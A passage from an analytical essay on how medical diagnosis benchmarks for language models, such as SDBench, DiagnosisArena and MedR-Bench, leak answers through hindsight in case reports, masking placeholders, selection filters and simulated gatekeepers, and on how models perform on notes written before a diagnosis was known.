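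The test cases still included pathology results and descriptions of the images. In one case, a 78-year-old man has an ulcer on his penis, and the model reads the biopsy's cell markers and a genetic result before it has to name his lymphoma. A correct answer shows that the model can interpret a pathology report, which is useful, but the man's doctors had no such report when they first saw the ulcer.

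The builders then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Baichuan-M1 try each case twice, and discarded every case that any of them solved. This step can catch a cue in any form. If a textbook phrase or a well-chosen normal result is enough for GPT-4o to solve a case, the builders discard the case, even if it contains no disease name. But the step also discards cases that are easy without such cues, and a stronger model could still use cues that these three missed.

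The later steps have the opposite effect. Six models had to agree that a case contained enough clues, and DeepSeek-R1 had to settle on a related diagnosis over eight attempts. Physicians then removed cases with missing information or an ambiguous answer. The remaining 1,113 cases are hard, but each contains enough clues for a capable model to make at least some progress toward the diagnosis.

This selection also affects the scores. The best model, o3, ranked the right diagnosis first in 51.12% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 17.79%, 13.66 points more than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. The builders attribute this difference to DeepSeek-R1's ability to reason, but they had already removed every case that DeepSeek-V3 solved in two attempts, so DeepSeek-V3's score was bound to be low. They had also kept only cases where DeepSeek-R1 came close.

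To check for contamination, the builders compared accuracy by year of publication, since a model that had memorised older reports should do worse on those published after its training ended. In a pilot set of 690 reports from 2022 to 2024, most models' scores hardly changed from year to year, though Baichuan-M1's dipped slightly in 2024. The finished benchmark showed no clear trend either, but this is weaker evidence against contamination, because filtering would already have removed most of the cases that the three filtering models had memorised.

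### Removing the name, or using newer reports

For *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) took 3,562 reports from a single journal and had GPT-4o-mini remove the diagnosis and everything that happened after it. When they read 35 of the edited cases, 5 still named the disease. They ran a second pass, telling the model which name to look for, and found no mentions in another 35 cases. With such a small sample, up to about 8% of the cases, or nearly 300, could still contain the name.

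The reports date from 2012 to 2020, and Perets and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been in the models' training data. The researchers did not try to address selection or emphasis, and doing so would have conflicted with their aim of using the reports as examples of real and unusual patients.

In the multiple-choice version, the wording of the options can also hint at the answer. The right answer keeps the wording of the report, while the wrong ones come from a standard list of diagnosis codes. For a patient with Gorlin syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes skin cancers, two of the three wrong options end in "right eye". Without reading the case, a model might guess which option a doctor had written. GPT-4o chose correctly 87.9% of the time, and the weakest of the 13 models scored 77.5%. Perets and colleagues don't report how the models did with the options alone, which would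 show how much the wording helps.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, put more effort into avoiding contamination. All 1,453 cases in their benchmark, MedR-Bench, come from reports published after July 2024. Two of the five models they tested had a stated training cut-off before then, but the developers of the other three hadn't disclosed one. Using recent reports also becomes less effective over time, because newer models may well have been trained on them.

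GPT-4o reorganised each report into a summary of the case, the authors' reasoning, and the diagnosis or treatment, which keeps the answer separate from what the tested model reads. For the 957 diagnosis cases, Qiu and colleagues could also hold back the test results. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 89.76% of cases when it had every result and in 71.79% when it had to request them in a single round. The patient's history came from the same published report in both conditions, so any hindsight in it would have helped the model both times, and the 18-point drop measures the value of the missing results.

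### Masking, and what a placeholder gives away

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2026) went further than the others in hiding the answer in *MMRareBench*. They used Wu and colleagues' list of reports to write 1,756 questions, most with several medical images, about 403 rare diseases. The questions cover diagnosis, treatment, comparing images and choosing the next test.

For every question, the builders removed the title, abstract and conclusion, where authors usually state the diagnosis. For questions about the diagnosis or the next test, they also replaced the disease's name and its catalogued synonyms with a placeholder. They redacted figure and table captions too, because a caption that describes a biopsy, for example, can reveal the diagnosis without naming it. They left the captions in for questions about treatment, where the model is told the diagnosis anyway.

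An automatic check rejected any case in which the mask had failed to hide the diagnosis. A further audit for leaks, damaged images and badly formed records removed about 30% of the candidates. Ning and colleagues don't say how many of these were removed because of leaks.

A placeholder hides a word but shows where it was. If a text says that a man had taken hydroxychloroquine since 2015 for a masked disease, the reader learns that he already had the disease and which drug he took for it. If builders mask only the answer, a model that learned this rule could also rule out every disease that the text still names.

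Zhu and colleagues found that replacing diagnosis terms with a placeholder made their test easier. Their word-based classifier chose the right group of diagnoses for 49.1% of 1,760 patients with the original summaries and 52.5% with the placeholder, or about 60 more patients. They recommend deleting the terms instead, because the placeholder acted as a cue and deletion didn't create one.

It's odd that hiding a word should help the classifier more than showing it. This may be because the placeholder replaces many terms, each too rare for the classifier to learn much from, with a single common one. Doctors are more likely to have already named a disease in some conditions than in others, so the placeholder itself can be a clue to the diagnosis. A language model processes text differently and might gain more or less from the masking.

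The summaries in this experiment had passed a leakage filter like DiagGym's, which uses a language model to check whether the text directly contains the name of the diagnosis. Nearly half of them still contained a diagnosis word.

Removing every diagnosis name would still leave most of the useful text. Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnosis terms and words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and past illnesses, then retrained the classifier. It was still right for 49.9% of patients, compared with 35.8% when it had only the chief complaint. Much of the remaining text describes symptoms, which a builder has to keep for there to be a case to diagnose.

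The table sets out what each group of builders did about the three problems.

| Benchmark | Contamination | Naming of the answer | Selection and emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning, by Wu and colleagues | Some recent reports; builders can add new ones | Early cut-off, ban on hints, check by a second model | Test cases must need several clues |
| *DiagnosisArena* | Comparison of accuracy by year | Removal of treatment and disease names | Removal of cases that any of three models solved |
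| CUPCase, by Perets and colleagues | None | Two passes to remove the diagnosis | None |
| MedR-Bench, by Qiu and colleagues | Only reports published after July 2024 | Diagnosis stored apart from the case | Test results held back, history unchanged |
| MMRareBench, by Ning and colleagues | None described | Three layers of masking and an audit | None, apart from the removal of captions |

Of the entries in the last column, those for MedCaseReasoning and DiagnosisArena come closest to addressing the problem, and both involve discarding whole cases. No builder in the table added or removed findings to make the remaining cases more like the patients' records.

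### Stopping the case early

Builders can also keep the original wording but show the model only the beginning. Perets and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first fifth of each case, fewer than 200 tokens on average. It still chose the right option 76.8% of the time. When it had to write its own diagnosis, its score was 88.6% of what it got with the full text. The researchers see this as a sign that language models could help with early diagnosis.

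The written diagnoses are poor evidence for that. Perets and colleagues scored them with BERTScore, which measures how similar two pieces of text are in meaning and gives a good deal of credit to a wrong disease of the right general kind. With the first fifth of the text, GPT-4o scored 67.7 out of 100, about the same as the wrong multiple-choice options, which averaged between 68 and 69.5 when the researchers compared them with the right answers on the same measure.

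The multiple-choice result is more impressive, but the odd wording of the options may explain some of it. The experiment can't show whether the rest came from sound reasoning or from an opening paragraph that an author had written with the diagnosis in mind.

In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues divided cases more carefully. For their benchmark, CPC-Bench, ten physicians marked the events in a sample of NEJM conferences. An event is a stretch of text about the patient at one time and place, such as at home during the three months before admission. The researchers used these annotations to develop and check an automatic method, which marked the rest of the cases. They then gave models up to five events, one after another, and asked for ten possible diagnoses each time.

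The main test used 377 conferences from 2015 to early 2025. With the complete presentation, o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of them and in its top ten in 84%. In an earlier study of 302 conferences, 20 physicians who could search the internet ranked the right diagnosis first in 24%. The physicians read the same kind of text, so they could also have used any hindsight cues, but a model trained on thousands of case reports may be better at using them.

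After the first event alone, o3's ten suggestions included the right diagnosis in only 27% of cases. By the fifth event, that figure had risen by 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 36). GPT-4o started at 24% but gained only 15 points. Most of these openings evidently don't reveal the diagnosis, even to a model with ten guesses, which is somewhat reassuring about the NEJM series. Much of o3's accuracy on the full text therefore depends on later findings.

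To test one form of selection directly, Buckley and colleagues also removed the normal findings that a doctor would have had to look for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. Top-1 accuracy fell by about 4% to 5% on average. Normal findings help with diagnosis by ruling diseases out, so the case report writer's choice of which ones to include probably accounts for only part of this fairly small drop. The experiment didn't test the writer's choice of abnormal findings, which may well matter more.

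Staging can also reveal weaknesses that a score for the final diagnosis alone would hide. In the PrIME-LLM study (April 2026), 21 models worked through 29 vignettes in stages. They were over 90% accurate on final diagnoses, but their differential diagnoses were weak. However, hindsight affects the early stages of a vignette as much as the late ones, because the writer already knows the diagnosis.

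Cutting a case report off early removes later findings, such as a biopsy result or the response to a drug, but it doesn't change what the author chose to put in the opening paragraph.

Cutting a case early can even put hindsight into the first stage of a test, because builders divide the case by when things happened rather than when someone wrote them down. In the invented POEMS case, the man's skin began to darken months before the biopsy, but his doctor noticed it only afterward. A report that tells the illness in order will mention the darkening near the beginning, so the first stage of a test built from that report would give the model one of the last facts the treating doctors learned.

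The same difficulty applies to events described as happening "at home during the three months before admission". No doctor was there to take notes, so the account comes from later conversations, and its author knew how the illness had ended by the time of publication. A staged test could avoid this by releasing facts in the order they were recorded, as the Stanford course tried to do with its patients' hospital records. Published reports seldom include the date each fact was recorded, so a builder who has only the report can't reconstruct that order.

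## Does making the model ask for each finding remove the hindsight?

Test builders who can't tell when doctors learned each fact can still withhold the facts until the model asks for them. The model then has to choose what to ask, and it doesn't receive a telling detail just because the case report's author put it in the first paragraph. The best-known test of this kind is Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which Nori and colleagues built from NEJM conferences in 2025. They write that their method "removes spoilers and hindsight bias" from the published cases. It seems to deal with the spoilers fairly well, but much of the hindsight is in parts of a case that stay the same when the model has to ask for findings.

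### How SDBench works

The benchmark contains 304 consecutive conferences from 2017 to 2025. Each case begins with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs haven't helped. The model can then ask about the history or examination and order tests as often as it likes before giving a single final diagnosis.

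A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the gatekeeper. It has the whole article, including the confirmed diagnosis, and answers under rules that physicians devised. It may report only what a doctor could have learned from that question or test. Requests must be specific, so it gives a result for a complete blood count but not for "blood work". It doesn't interpret results. If a finding would settle the diagnosis, the gatekeeper gives it only when the model being tested orders the exact test that produces it.

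A third model, o3, compares the final answer with the confirmed diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and roughly means that the patient would get the same treatment. When physicians marked 112 of the same answers, they disagreed with o3 on five, and they thought its grading was too strict on four of those.

SDBench also estimates what each diagnosis would have cost, since a model could otherwise order every test. A visit costs $300 no matter how many questions the model asks, and test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list.

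### Why "Not Available" was a clue

In early trials, physicians and models often requested information that the article didn't include, and the gatekeeper answered "Not Available". Nori and colleagues found that this reply revealed which requests departed from the published workup and discouraged reasonable alternatives. If a model orders a ceruloplasmin level to check for Wilson's disease, "Not Available" suggests that the patient's doctors never seriously considered the disease, or that the author didn't think the result worth printing. After a few such replies, a model could narrow down the diagnosis without learning anything about the patient.

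So the gatekeeper now invents a result for anything the article doesn't cover. The result has to fit the rest of the case, and neither a model nor a physician taking the test can tell it from a recorded one.

A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the replies, some recorded and some invented. They looked for hints at the diagnosis, results that nobody had ordered, interpretations, and decisive findings that came too early. They flagged eight as possible problems and, after discussing them, decided that none had leaked the diagnosis.

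With no leaks in 508 replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The physicians who took the test made about 14 requests per case, so at that rate up to 8% of cases would contain a leak. This is reassuring about outright leaks, but the reviewers judged whether each reply was inappropriate, not whether an invented result was more typical of the disease than the patient's real result would have been. A raised white cell count in a patient with an infection would not look inappropriate, even if the real patient's count had been normal.

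### The scores, and how the physicians worked

Nori and colleagues tested ordinary language models and their own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending and a fifth checks for mistakes. The panel then agrees on a question to ask, a test to order or a final diagnosis.

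| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, low-cost setting | 304 | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, a single panel reduced costs by a statistically significant amount compared with the plain model, but its gain in accuracy wasn't significant. Combining several panels produced a significant gain in accuracy.

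King and Nori (2025) emphasised in Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that the best system was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions to the same gatekeeper and could not consult search engines, language models, textbooks or colleagues. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The most accurate physician got 41% right.

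King and Nori explain that these restrictions allowed a fair comparison with unaided human performance. The ban on search engines also stopped the physicians from finding the published articles. The 19.9% measures how often a generalist working alone reached the diagnosis in about 12 minutes. But Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a family doctor would refer most of these patients to a specialist, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a hospital would reach the diagnosis.

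The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, which the researchers had kept hidden while developing MAI-DxO. Most of these cases were published after the models' training data ended, and the models did slightly better on them than on the full set. The high scores are therefore unlikely to be the result of the models having seen the cases in training.

Surprisingly, o3 scored higher when it started with two sentences and had to ask for each finding than when it had the complete presentation. With the complete presentation, it ranked the right diagnosis first in only 60% of Buckley and colleagues' NEJM conferences. The marking rules and the cases differ, but a larger reason is probably that the presentation normally stops before the test that settled the diagnosis. SDBench's gatekeeper has the result of that test and will report it to a model that orders it. This is realistic, since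 doctors order biopsies too, but it means that a model asking for findings one by one can end up with more evidence than it would get from reading the presentation.

### What the gatekeeper removes and what it leaves

The gatekeeper removes some hindsight cues. The model no longer sees how the author ordered the findings or how many sentences the author gave each one. It also has to ask about a subject before it receives any information about it. In the case of bird fancier's lung described earlier, the gatekeeper would not mention the budgerigars unless the model asked about pets.

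The opening can still contain hindsight, because it is an abstract of the whole case written by someone who knew the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues print one about a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure. It mentions shadows on his lung images and a single blood result, a haematocrit of 56.9%, meaning red cells make up an unusually large share of his blood. That combination could well make a specialist think of hantavirus, an infection people catch from rodents. The abstract's author chose this result from the dozens of blood results a hospital would have had for such a patient by then.

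Another opening describes a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue at the back of her abdomen, in the middle of her chest and around her heart and blood vessels. The researchers ran her case through MAI-DxO on the day the journal published it. According to the gatekeeper's later replies, she had been breathless for about two months, and a scan had first shown the thickening only eight days earlier. The model therefore began with a finding that had taken her doctors about seven weeks to obtain and that rules out most causes of breathlessness, including ordinary heart failure.

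A simple way to measure how much the openings reveal is to have a model diagnose from them alone, as the Instant Answer version of MAI-DxO does. If its accuracy were close to the full system's, the questions and tests would be contributing little. Nori and colleagues plot its accuracy on a chart but don't give the figure in the text.

The gatekeeper's answers also contain hindsight, because it takes them from the finished article and has no record of when anyone learned each fact. In the invented POEMS case, a model that asked about skin changes in its first turn would be told about the darkening that the man's doctors noticed only after the biopsy. A real patient may also forget something or hide it. In one SDBench case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked directly whether he had, was told yes, and reached the diagnosis for $795, while o3 ordered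 brain scans and got it wrong. It was a good question, but the man's own doctors might not have got the same answer the first time they asked.

The case report's wording can also remain when a model has to ask for each finding. When MAI-DxO asked the 63-year-old woman to describe her problems in her own words, the reply included "orthopnea", "anorexia" and "polydipsia". The gatekeeper's rules require it to answer in clinical language, so a model still gets the textbook terms that an author may have substituted for the patient's own words.

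Making the model ask for each finding also doesn't change how the patients were chosen. Every SDBench patient has a disease that was judged worth presenting at a conference, and Nori and colleagues point out that none are healthy or have a harmless complaint. They therefore couldn't measure how often a system diagnoses a disease in someone who doesn't have one.

### Invented results that fit the answer

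The invented results are a source of hindsight that the original article didn't have. The transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case shows how this can happen. The researchers labelled each of the gatekeeper's 21 replies as real or synthetic, and 12 were synthetic. The model didn't see the labels.

After three rounds of questions, MAI-DxO's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can thicken the same tissues. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which abnormal immune cells build up in many organs, was second. MAI-DxO ordered an IgG4 level, and the gatekeeper returned a made-up normal result. Erdheim-Chester disease then moved to first place, and IgG4-related disease fell to third. A normal level is plausible for a patient with Erdheim-Chester disease, but the gatekeeper could fit the result to that disease only because it had the correct diagnosis on file.

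MAI-DxO then ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test. The gatekeeper invented the main biopsy report, which described foamy cells with the characteristic markers, and X-ray results that showed the typical hardening of the bones in both legs. The genetic result came from the article and showed a mutation common in Erdheim-Chester disease, so some of the evidence for the correct diagnosis was real. But a real patient with this disease might have had an unclear biopsy or normal X-rays, and the doctors would have had to continue without that evidence.

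The earlier calculation can show how much such inventions could matter. In it, 30% of patients with disease A and 30% of those with disease B had itching, but authors mentioned it far more often when the diagnosis was A. Now suppose a model asks about itching in every case. If the report mentions itching, the gatekeeper answers yes. If it doesn't, the gatekeeper has to invent an answer. Itching belongs to the standard description of A but not of B, so suppose the gatekeeper answers yes for half of the patients with A whose reports don't mention itching, and for none of those with B.

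| | Patient has A | Patient has B |
|---|---|---|
| Report mentions itching | 27% | 4.5% |
| Report doesn't, but the gatekeeper invents it | 36.5% | 0% |
| Model learns that the patient itches | 63.5% | 4.5% |

The likelihood ratio is now 0.635/0.045, or about 14. It was 6 for a mention in the written report and 1 for the itching itself. A positive answer raises the probability of A from 10% to 61%. In this example, the gatekeeper more than doubles the strength of the author's cue.

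A gatekeeper could in principle cancel the cue instead. The reports already mention itching for most of the patients with A who itch, but omit it for most of those with B. To restore the true rate of 30%, the gatekeeper would have to invent itching for about 4% of the patients with A whose reports don't mention it, and for 27% of such patients with B. This is the reverse of what a textbook would suggest, so the gatekeeper would need to know what authors tend to leave out. The percentages are made up, as before, but the problem arises whenever a model fills gaps with what is typical of the known disease.

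### Testing whether simulated results point to the diagnosis

Developers have mostly worried that a simulator will reveal the diagnosis if its instructions include it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 460 of their emergency patients by comparing simulated laboratory results with the real ones.

The tests covered two kinds of simulator. Prompted gatekeepers are general language models given instructions similar to SDBench's, and trained simulators have learned from real records to predict results. The main trained simulator was DiagGym, the virtual hospital whose case summaries HINDAUDIT also examined. DiagGym's developers trained it on MIMIC-IV and include the final diagnosis in the patient profile it reads. Each simulator received some or all of three versions of a patient's file: the discharge history with the diagnosis, the history without it, and only the sex and chief complaint.

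Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on real laboratory results alone to measure how strongly the results pointed to the right disease. Each classifier took one patient's results and assigned a probability to each of the 50 groups of diagnoses. If a simulator was leaking the answer, the classifier should have done better at diagnosing from simulated results than from real ones.

The cases were harder for the model. Adding the diagnosis to the simulator's file changed the signal by at most 1.4 percentage points, and it made no measurable difference for the prompted gatekeepers. The history had a slightly larger effect. Compared with the sex and complaint alone, the full file raised the average probability of the right diagnosis by 1.4 to 5.9 percentage points, and almost none of this came from the line that stated the diagnosis. This makes sense, because a model can infer bleeding from several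 paragraphs about black stools and a falling blood count. Deleting the diagnosis from a gatekeeper's file would therefore achieve little if the rest of the article stayed there.

The type of simulator mattered much more. Zhu and colleagues calculated how much of the real results' signal survived in the simulated ones:

retention = (p_sim − c) / (p_real − c)

Here p_sim and p_real are the average probabilities the classifier gave to the right diagnosis when it read simulated and real results, and c is chance, or 1/50. If the average were 0.07 for simulated results and 0.22 for real ones, retention would be (0.07 − 0.02)/(0.22 − 0.02), or 25%.

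The table shows retention when each simulator had the full file, including the diagnosis, and produced every result without seeing any real ones. One classifier was a linear model and the other used boosted decision trees, which can pick up combinations of results. The last two columns show how often a simulator replaced a surprisingly normal result with a typical abnormal one.

| Simulator | Retention, linear | Retention, boosted | Made typical, full file | Made typical, complaint only |
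|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, Qwen2.5-14B | 16% | 43% | 45% | 36% |
| Gatekeeper, Qwen2.5-32B | 32% | 58% | 61% | 39% |
| Gatekeeper, Qwen2.5-72B | 27% | 62% | 61% | 53% |
| Gatekeeper, Phi-4 | 20% | 49% | 62% | 48% |
| DiagGym | 72% | 76% | Not measured | Not measured |

Across all the tests, prompted gatekeepers kept 16% to 62% of the signal and trained simulators kept 70% to 84%. The 84% came from a small simulator that Zhu and colleagues trained themselves, which could see the patient's earlier real results. A gatekeeper's exact figure depends heavily on the classifier, but DiagGym kept much more of the signal with either classifier. DiagGym might have had an advantage if it had seen these patients in training, so the researchers also ran it on 225 cases that its developers had held back, and it kept about as much signal.

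A language model can write a believable potassium level for one patient without its results varying across thousands of patients as real ones do. A larger gatekeeper didn't clearly help, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen did about as well as the 32-billion one. These are older open models, and Zhu and colleagues warn against applying the figures to frontier systems. They didn't test o4-mini, which SDBench uses.

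The last two columns matter more for hindsight. Zhu and colleagues call a normal result atypical if at least 60% of patients with the same diagnosis have an abnormal one. An example might be a normal white cell count in a patient with a serious infection. The 32-billion-parameter gatekeeper changed 61% of such results to the usual abnormal ones when it had the full file, and 39% when it had only the sex and complaint. The 72-billion-parameter gatekeeper's rate rose from 53% to 58% when it received the history, and to 61% when it also received the diagnosis. So here too, the history seems to have raised the rate at least as much as the diagnosis did.

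### How weaker results can raise a score

Diagnosis should be harder when test results carry less information. Zhu and colleagues first checked this with an agent based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, which could order up to five panels of laboratory tests. It diagnosed 20.7% of patients correctly when given real results, 19.3% with simulated results and 19.6% with no results. The agent was hardly using the results, so the comparison couldn't show whether the simulator mattered.

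They then looked at 175 patients whose diagnoses fell into eight groups that doctors usually establish from these panels, such as kidney failure and urinary infection. A stronger agent, based on the 32-billion-parameter model, did use the results here. Its top-5 accuracy was 8.0 points higher with the gatekeeper's simulated results than with the patients' real ones (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 13.7). Yet the linear classifier gave the right diagnosis an average probability of only 0.110 from the simulated results, compared with 0.264 from the real ones.

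These findings can both be true because the agent and the classifier use the results differently. For example, a patient with kidney failure may have a near-normal level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, while her potassium, bicarbonate and blood count are each slightly off in a pattern common in kidney failure. The classifier has learned from thousands of patients to combine many such small signs, whereas a language model is more likely to look at the creatinine. If a gatekeeper instead reports a high creatinine and unremarkable values for everything else, it removes most of the pattern that the classifier uses but gives the agent the number it is most likely to use.

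Zhu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The gatekeeper hardly ever added words such as "elevated" that could have given the agent a hint, so wording is an unlikely explanation. But they chose this group of patients after the main test had failed, and didn't correct for making several comparisons. The gain in top-1 accuracy over real results was only 1.7 points and could easily be chance. The agent also scored 4.0 points higher in top-1 accuracy and 9.1 points higher in top-5 accuracy when the gatekeeper had the full file than when it had only the complaint. This fits the idea that hindsight helped, although the comparison can't separate the effect of the history from that of the diagnosis.

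If the explanation is right, the gatekeeper helps most with patients who should be the hardest to diagnose, those whose real results don't look like their disease. In SDBench, this could happen only when the article doesn't report a result. But in HINDAUDIT's simulations, the gatekeeper replaced every laboratory result, including those on file.

HINDAUDIT's tests also covered only laboratory results, which are mostly numbers. Scan and biopsy reports are prose, and a gatekeeper that has the diagnosis on file could describe the tissue in exactly the terms pathologists use for that disease, as in the invented biopsy for Erdheim-Chester disease. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be larger for such reports. NEJM cases often depend on them, so the finding that simulators leak very little may not apply to the most important test results in SDBench.

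### Other ways to answer the model's questions

One alternative is to keep the diagnosis from whoever answers the questions. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated clinic in which one language model plays the doctor and another plays the patient. The patient model's instructions include the symptoms, medical history and lifestyle but not the diagnosis. A separate measurement model supplies test results that match the patient's condition, according to *Adaptive Reasoning and Acting in Medical Language Agents* (2024). The benchmark collection *Medmarks* (2026) includes AgentClinic and gives the doctor model up to 20 turns by default.

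Withholding the diagnosis stops the simulated patient from revealing it, but someone still chose the patient's symptoms to fit that diagnosis. In one part of AgentClinic, the symptoms come from exam-style questions, whose writers started from the answer, and in another part they come from NEJM image challenges.

Schmidgall and colleagues report that accuracy on the exam questions could fall to less than a tenth of its original level when a model had to hold a conversation. This fall doesn't measure how much hindsight was in the original questions. A model that asks about a decisive symptom gets both real evidence and any cue from hindsight, and it misses both if it doesn't ask.

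The same applies to VivaBench, which imitates the oral examinations that medical students take. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) had models question and examine a simulated patient, give a provisional diagnosis, and then order tests before giving a final one. The cases that passed human review all came from published case reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models, ranked the right diagnosis first in 17% of cases before ordering tests, in 35% at the end, and in 69% when it read everything at once. The last two scores both depend on the findings each case report's author chose to include, so the 34-point difference mainly reflects how well the model asks for them.

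If a case report doesn't mention a standard blood test, VivaBench returns a normal value. For other missing tests, it answers "not available". Chiu and colleagues, who designed VivaBench, say this prevents leaks, but Nori and colleagues, who designed SDBench, had found that answering "not available" gave clues.

When a case report leaves out a test result, VivaBench reports it as normal, which gives the model another cue. Real patients often have a slightly low sodium or a raised liver enzyme unrelated to their illness. If the author leaves these out, the only abnormal blood tests left are the ones the author thought worth mentioning, and a model could learn that any abnormal result is important. The selection of cases may strengthen this cue, since Chiu and colleagues gave priority to those that "follow clear diagnostic pathways".

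*DDx-TRACE* (2026) contains 211 teaching cases in neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and nervous system, and uses no invented findings. The model starts with the patient's background and clinical history, without scan findings, and receives real images only if it requests a study that the patient had. Physicians marked which studies were essential for each diagnosis, and the scoring records both when a model first names the right disease and when it has also seen all the essential evidence. Models sometimes named the disease without having seen that evidence.

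Such a guess could come from luck, sound knowledge of which diseases are common, or a cue in the history. The scoring can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does identify cases whose opening may reveal too much. SDBench's builders could run a similar check by asking the model for its leading diagnosis after every reply and measuring how often it was right before any informative test.

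Builders can also return only results from hospital records, as MIMIC-CDM does. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) takes this approach with 1,834 emergency patients who had abdominal pain from one of nine causes. If the hospital never did a test, the program reports that no result was recorded and still charges the model for ordering it. Using recorded results avoids findings made up to fit the answer and preserves each patient's atypical values. The gaps still show which tests the treating doctors thought unnecessary, although the doctors made those decisions during the patient's care and not afterwards.

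The model in *Safe to Stop?* also begins with a history of the present illness. Since MIMIC-IV lacks emergency doctors' notes, that history presumably comes from the discharge summary, which is written after the stay is over. The model can order a blood count and get the patient's real result, but it chooses the test after reading that history.

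## How do models do on notes written before the diagnosis was known?

The most direct way to test whether models also score well outside written-up cases is to give them notes that hospital staff wrote while still unsure of the diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) did this with 76 emergency patients in Boston. OpenAI's o1 did better than two physicians who read the same notes. Several other tests use hospital records, but many of those records are discharge summaries, which are written at the end of a patient's stay.

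### Seventy-six emergency patients

All the patients came to the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center within the same two weeks, and doctors then admitted them to a general medical ward or an intensive care unit. According to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the researchers picked 80 patients at random and copied text from the electronic record at three points in each visit. Two physicians read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. The preprint reports on 79 patients and the published article on 76, with similar results.

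At each point, o1, the older GPT-4o and two internal medicine physicians suggested diagnoses from the text, and the researchers kept the first five from each. The table gives the share of patients for whom those five included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the visit | Main contents of the text | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Nurse's note, chief complaint, vital signs | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
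| End of the emergency visit | Emergency doctor's notes, scan reports, blood results | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the ward or intensive care | Admitting team's notes | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the two physicians for 42 and 38. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission, where o1 was right for only two more patients than the better physician. With so few patients, each percentage could be off by about 10 points either way.

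These results are good evidence that a model can do well without a polished text written after the diagnosis is known. The triage nurses didn't know the diagnosis, yet o1 listed it for two-thirds of the patients. Its lead over the physicians was also largest when the notes were shortest. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and current models would probably do at least as well.

The 67.1% is much higher than the 25% that models averaged on HINDAUDIT's reconstructed arrival records, but the two tests are very different. HINDAUDIT's models were much smaller than o1, had no nurse's note to read, and had to rank the right group of diagnoses first. In Boston, o1 could list five diagnoses for each patient and got credit for near misses. If a patient is feverish and short of breath, a list of five common causes will often include the right one.

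The two physicians who had settled the final diagnoses also marked the lists, without being told who had written them. To hide the source, the researchers used software to reduce each answer to a plain ranked list and spell out abbreviations. Asked to identify the source, one marker answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of the lists. The other did so for 83.6% and identified the source correctly for 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, the second marker guessed wrongly for only about 1%, and so could recognise the source of roughly one list in seven. This could have biased the marking, but probably not enough to explain o1's lead at triage.

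The comparison physicians worked in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. They weren't treating these patients, so they couldn't ask questions or see how ill someone looked. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, partly because emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and whether to admit the patient before they know the exact diagnosis.

### What an early note already contains

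The staff who wrote these notes didn't know the final diagnosis, but they had suspicions. According to the preprint, the triage data included a "presumptive diagnosis". If that field listed pneumonia and the patient had pneumonia, o1 could get the diagnosis right by repeating it.

The later notes contained more of the doctors' thinking. The emergency doctor's notes included a section on medical decision-making, and the admitting team's included an "assessment and plan", where doctors normally write down what they think is wrong. So at the admission stage, o1 had other doctors' opinions as well as the patient's findings. A second opinion often works this way, but the 81.6% doesn't show what o1 could have concluded from the findings alone. It would help to know how often the treating doctors' own assessment was right, but the article doesn't report this.

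A doctor's suspicion also affects which findings the doctor looks for and records, as with the invented patient whose doctor suspected diabetes. A doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung will ask about long flights and swollen calves, and will probably record the answers even if they are "no". A reader can often tell from those answers what the doctor suspected.

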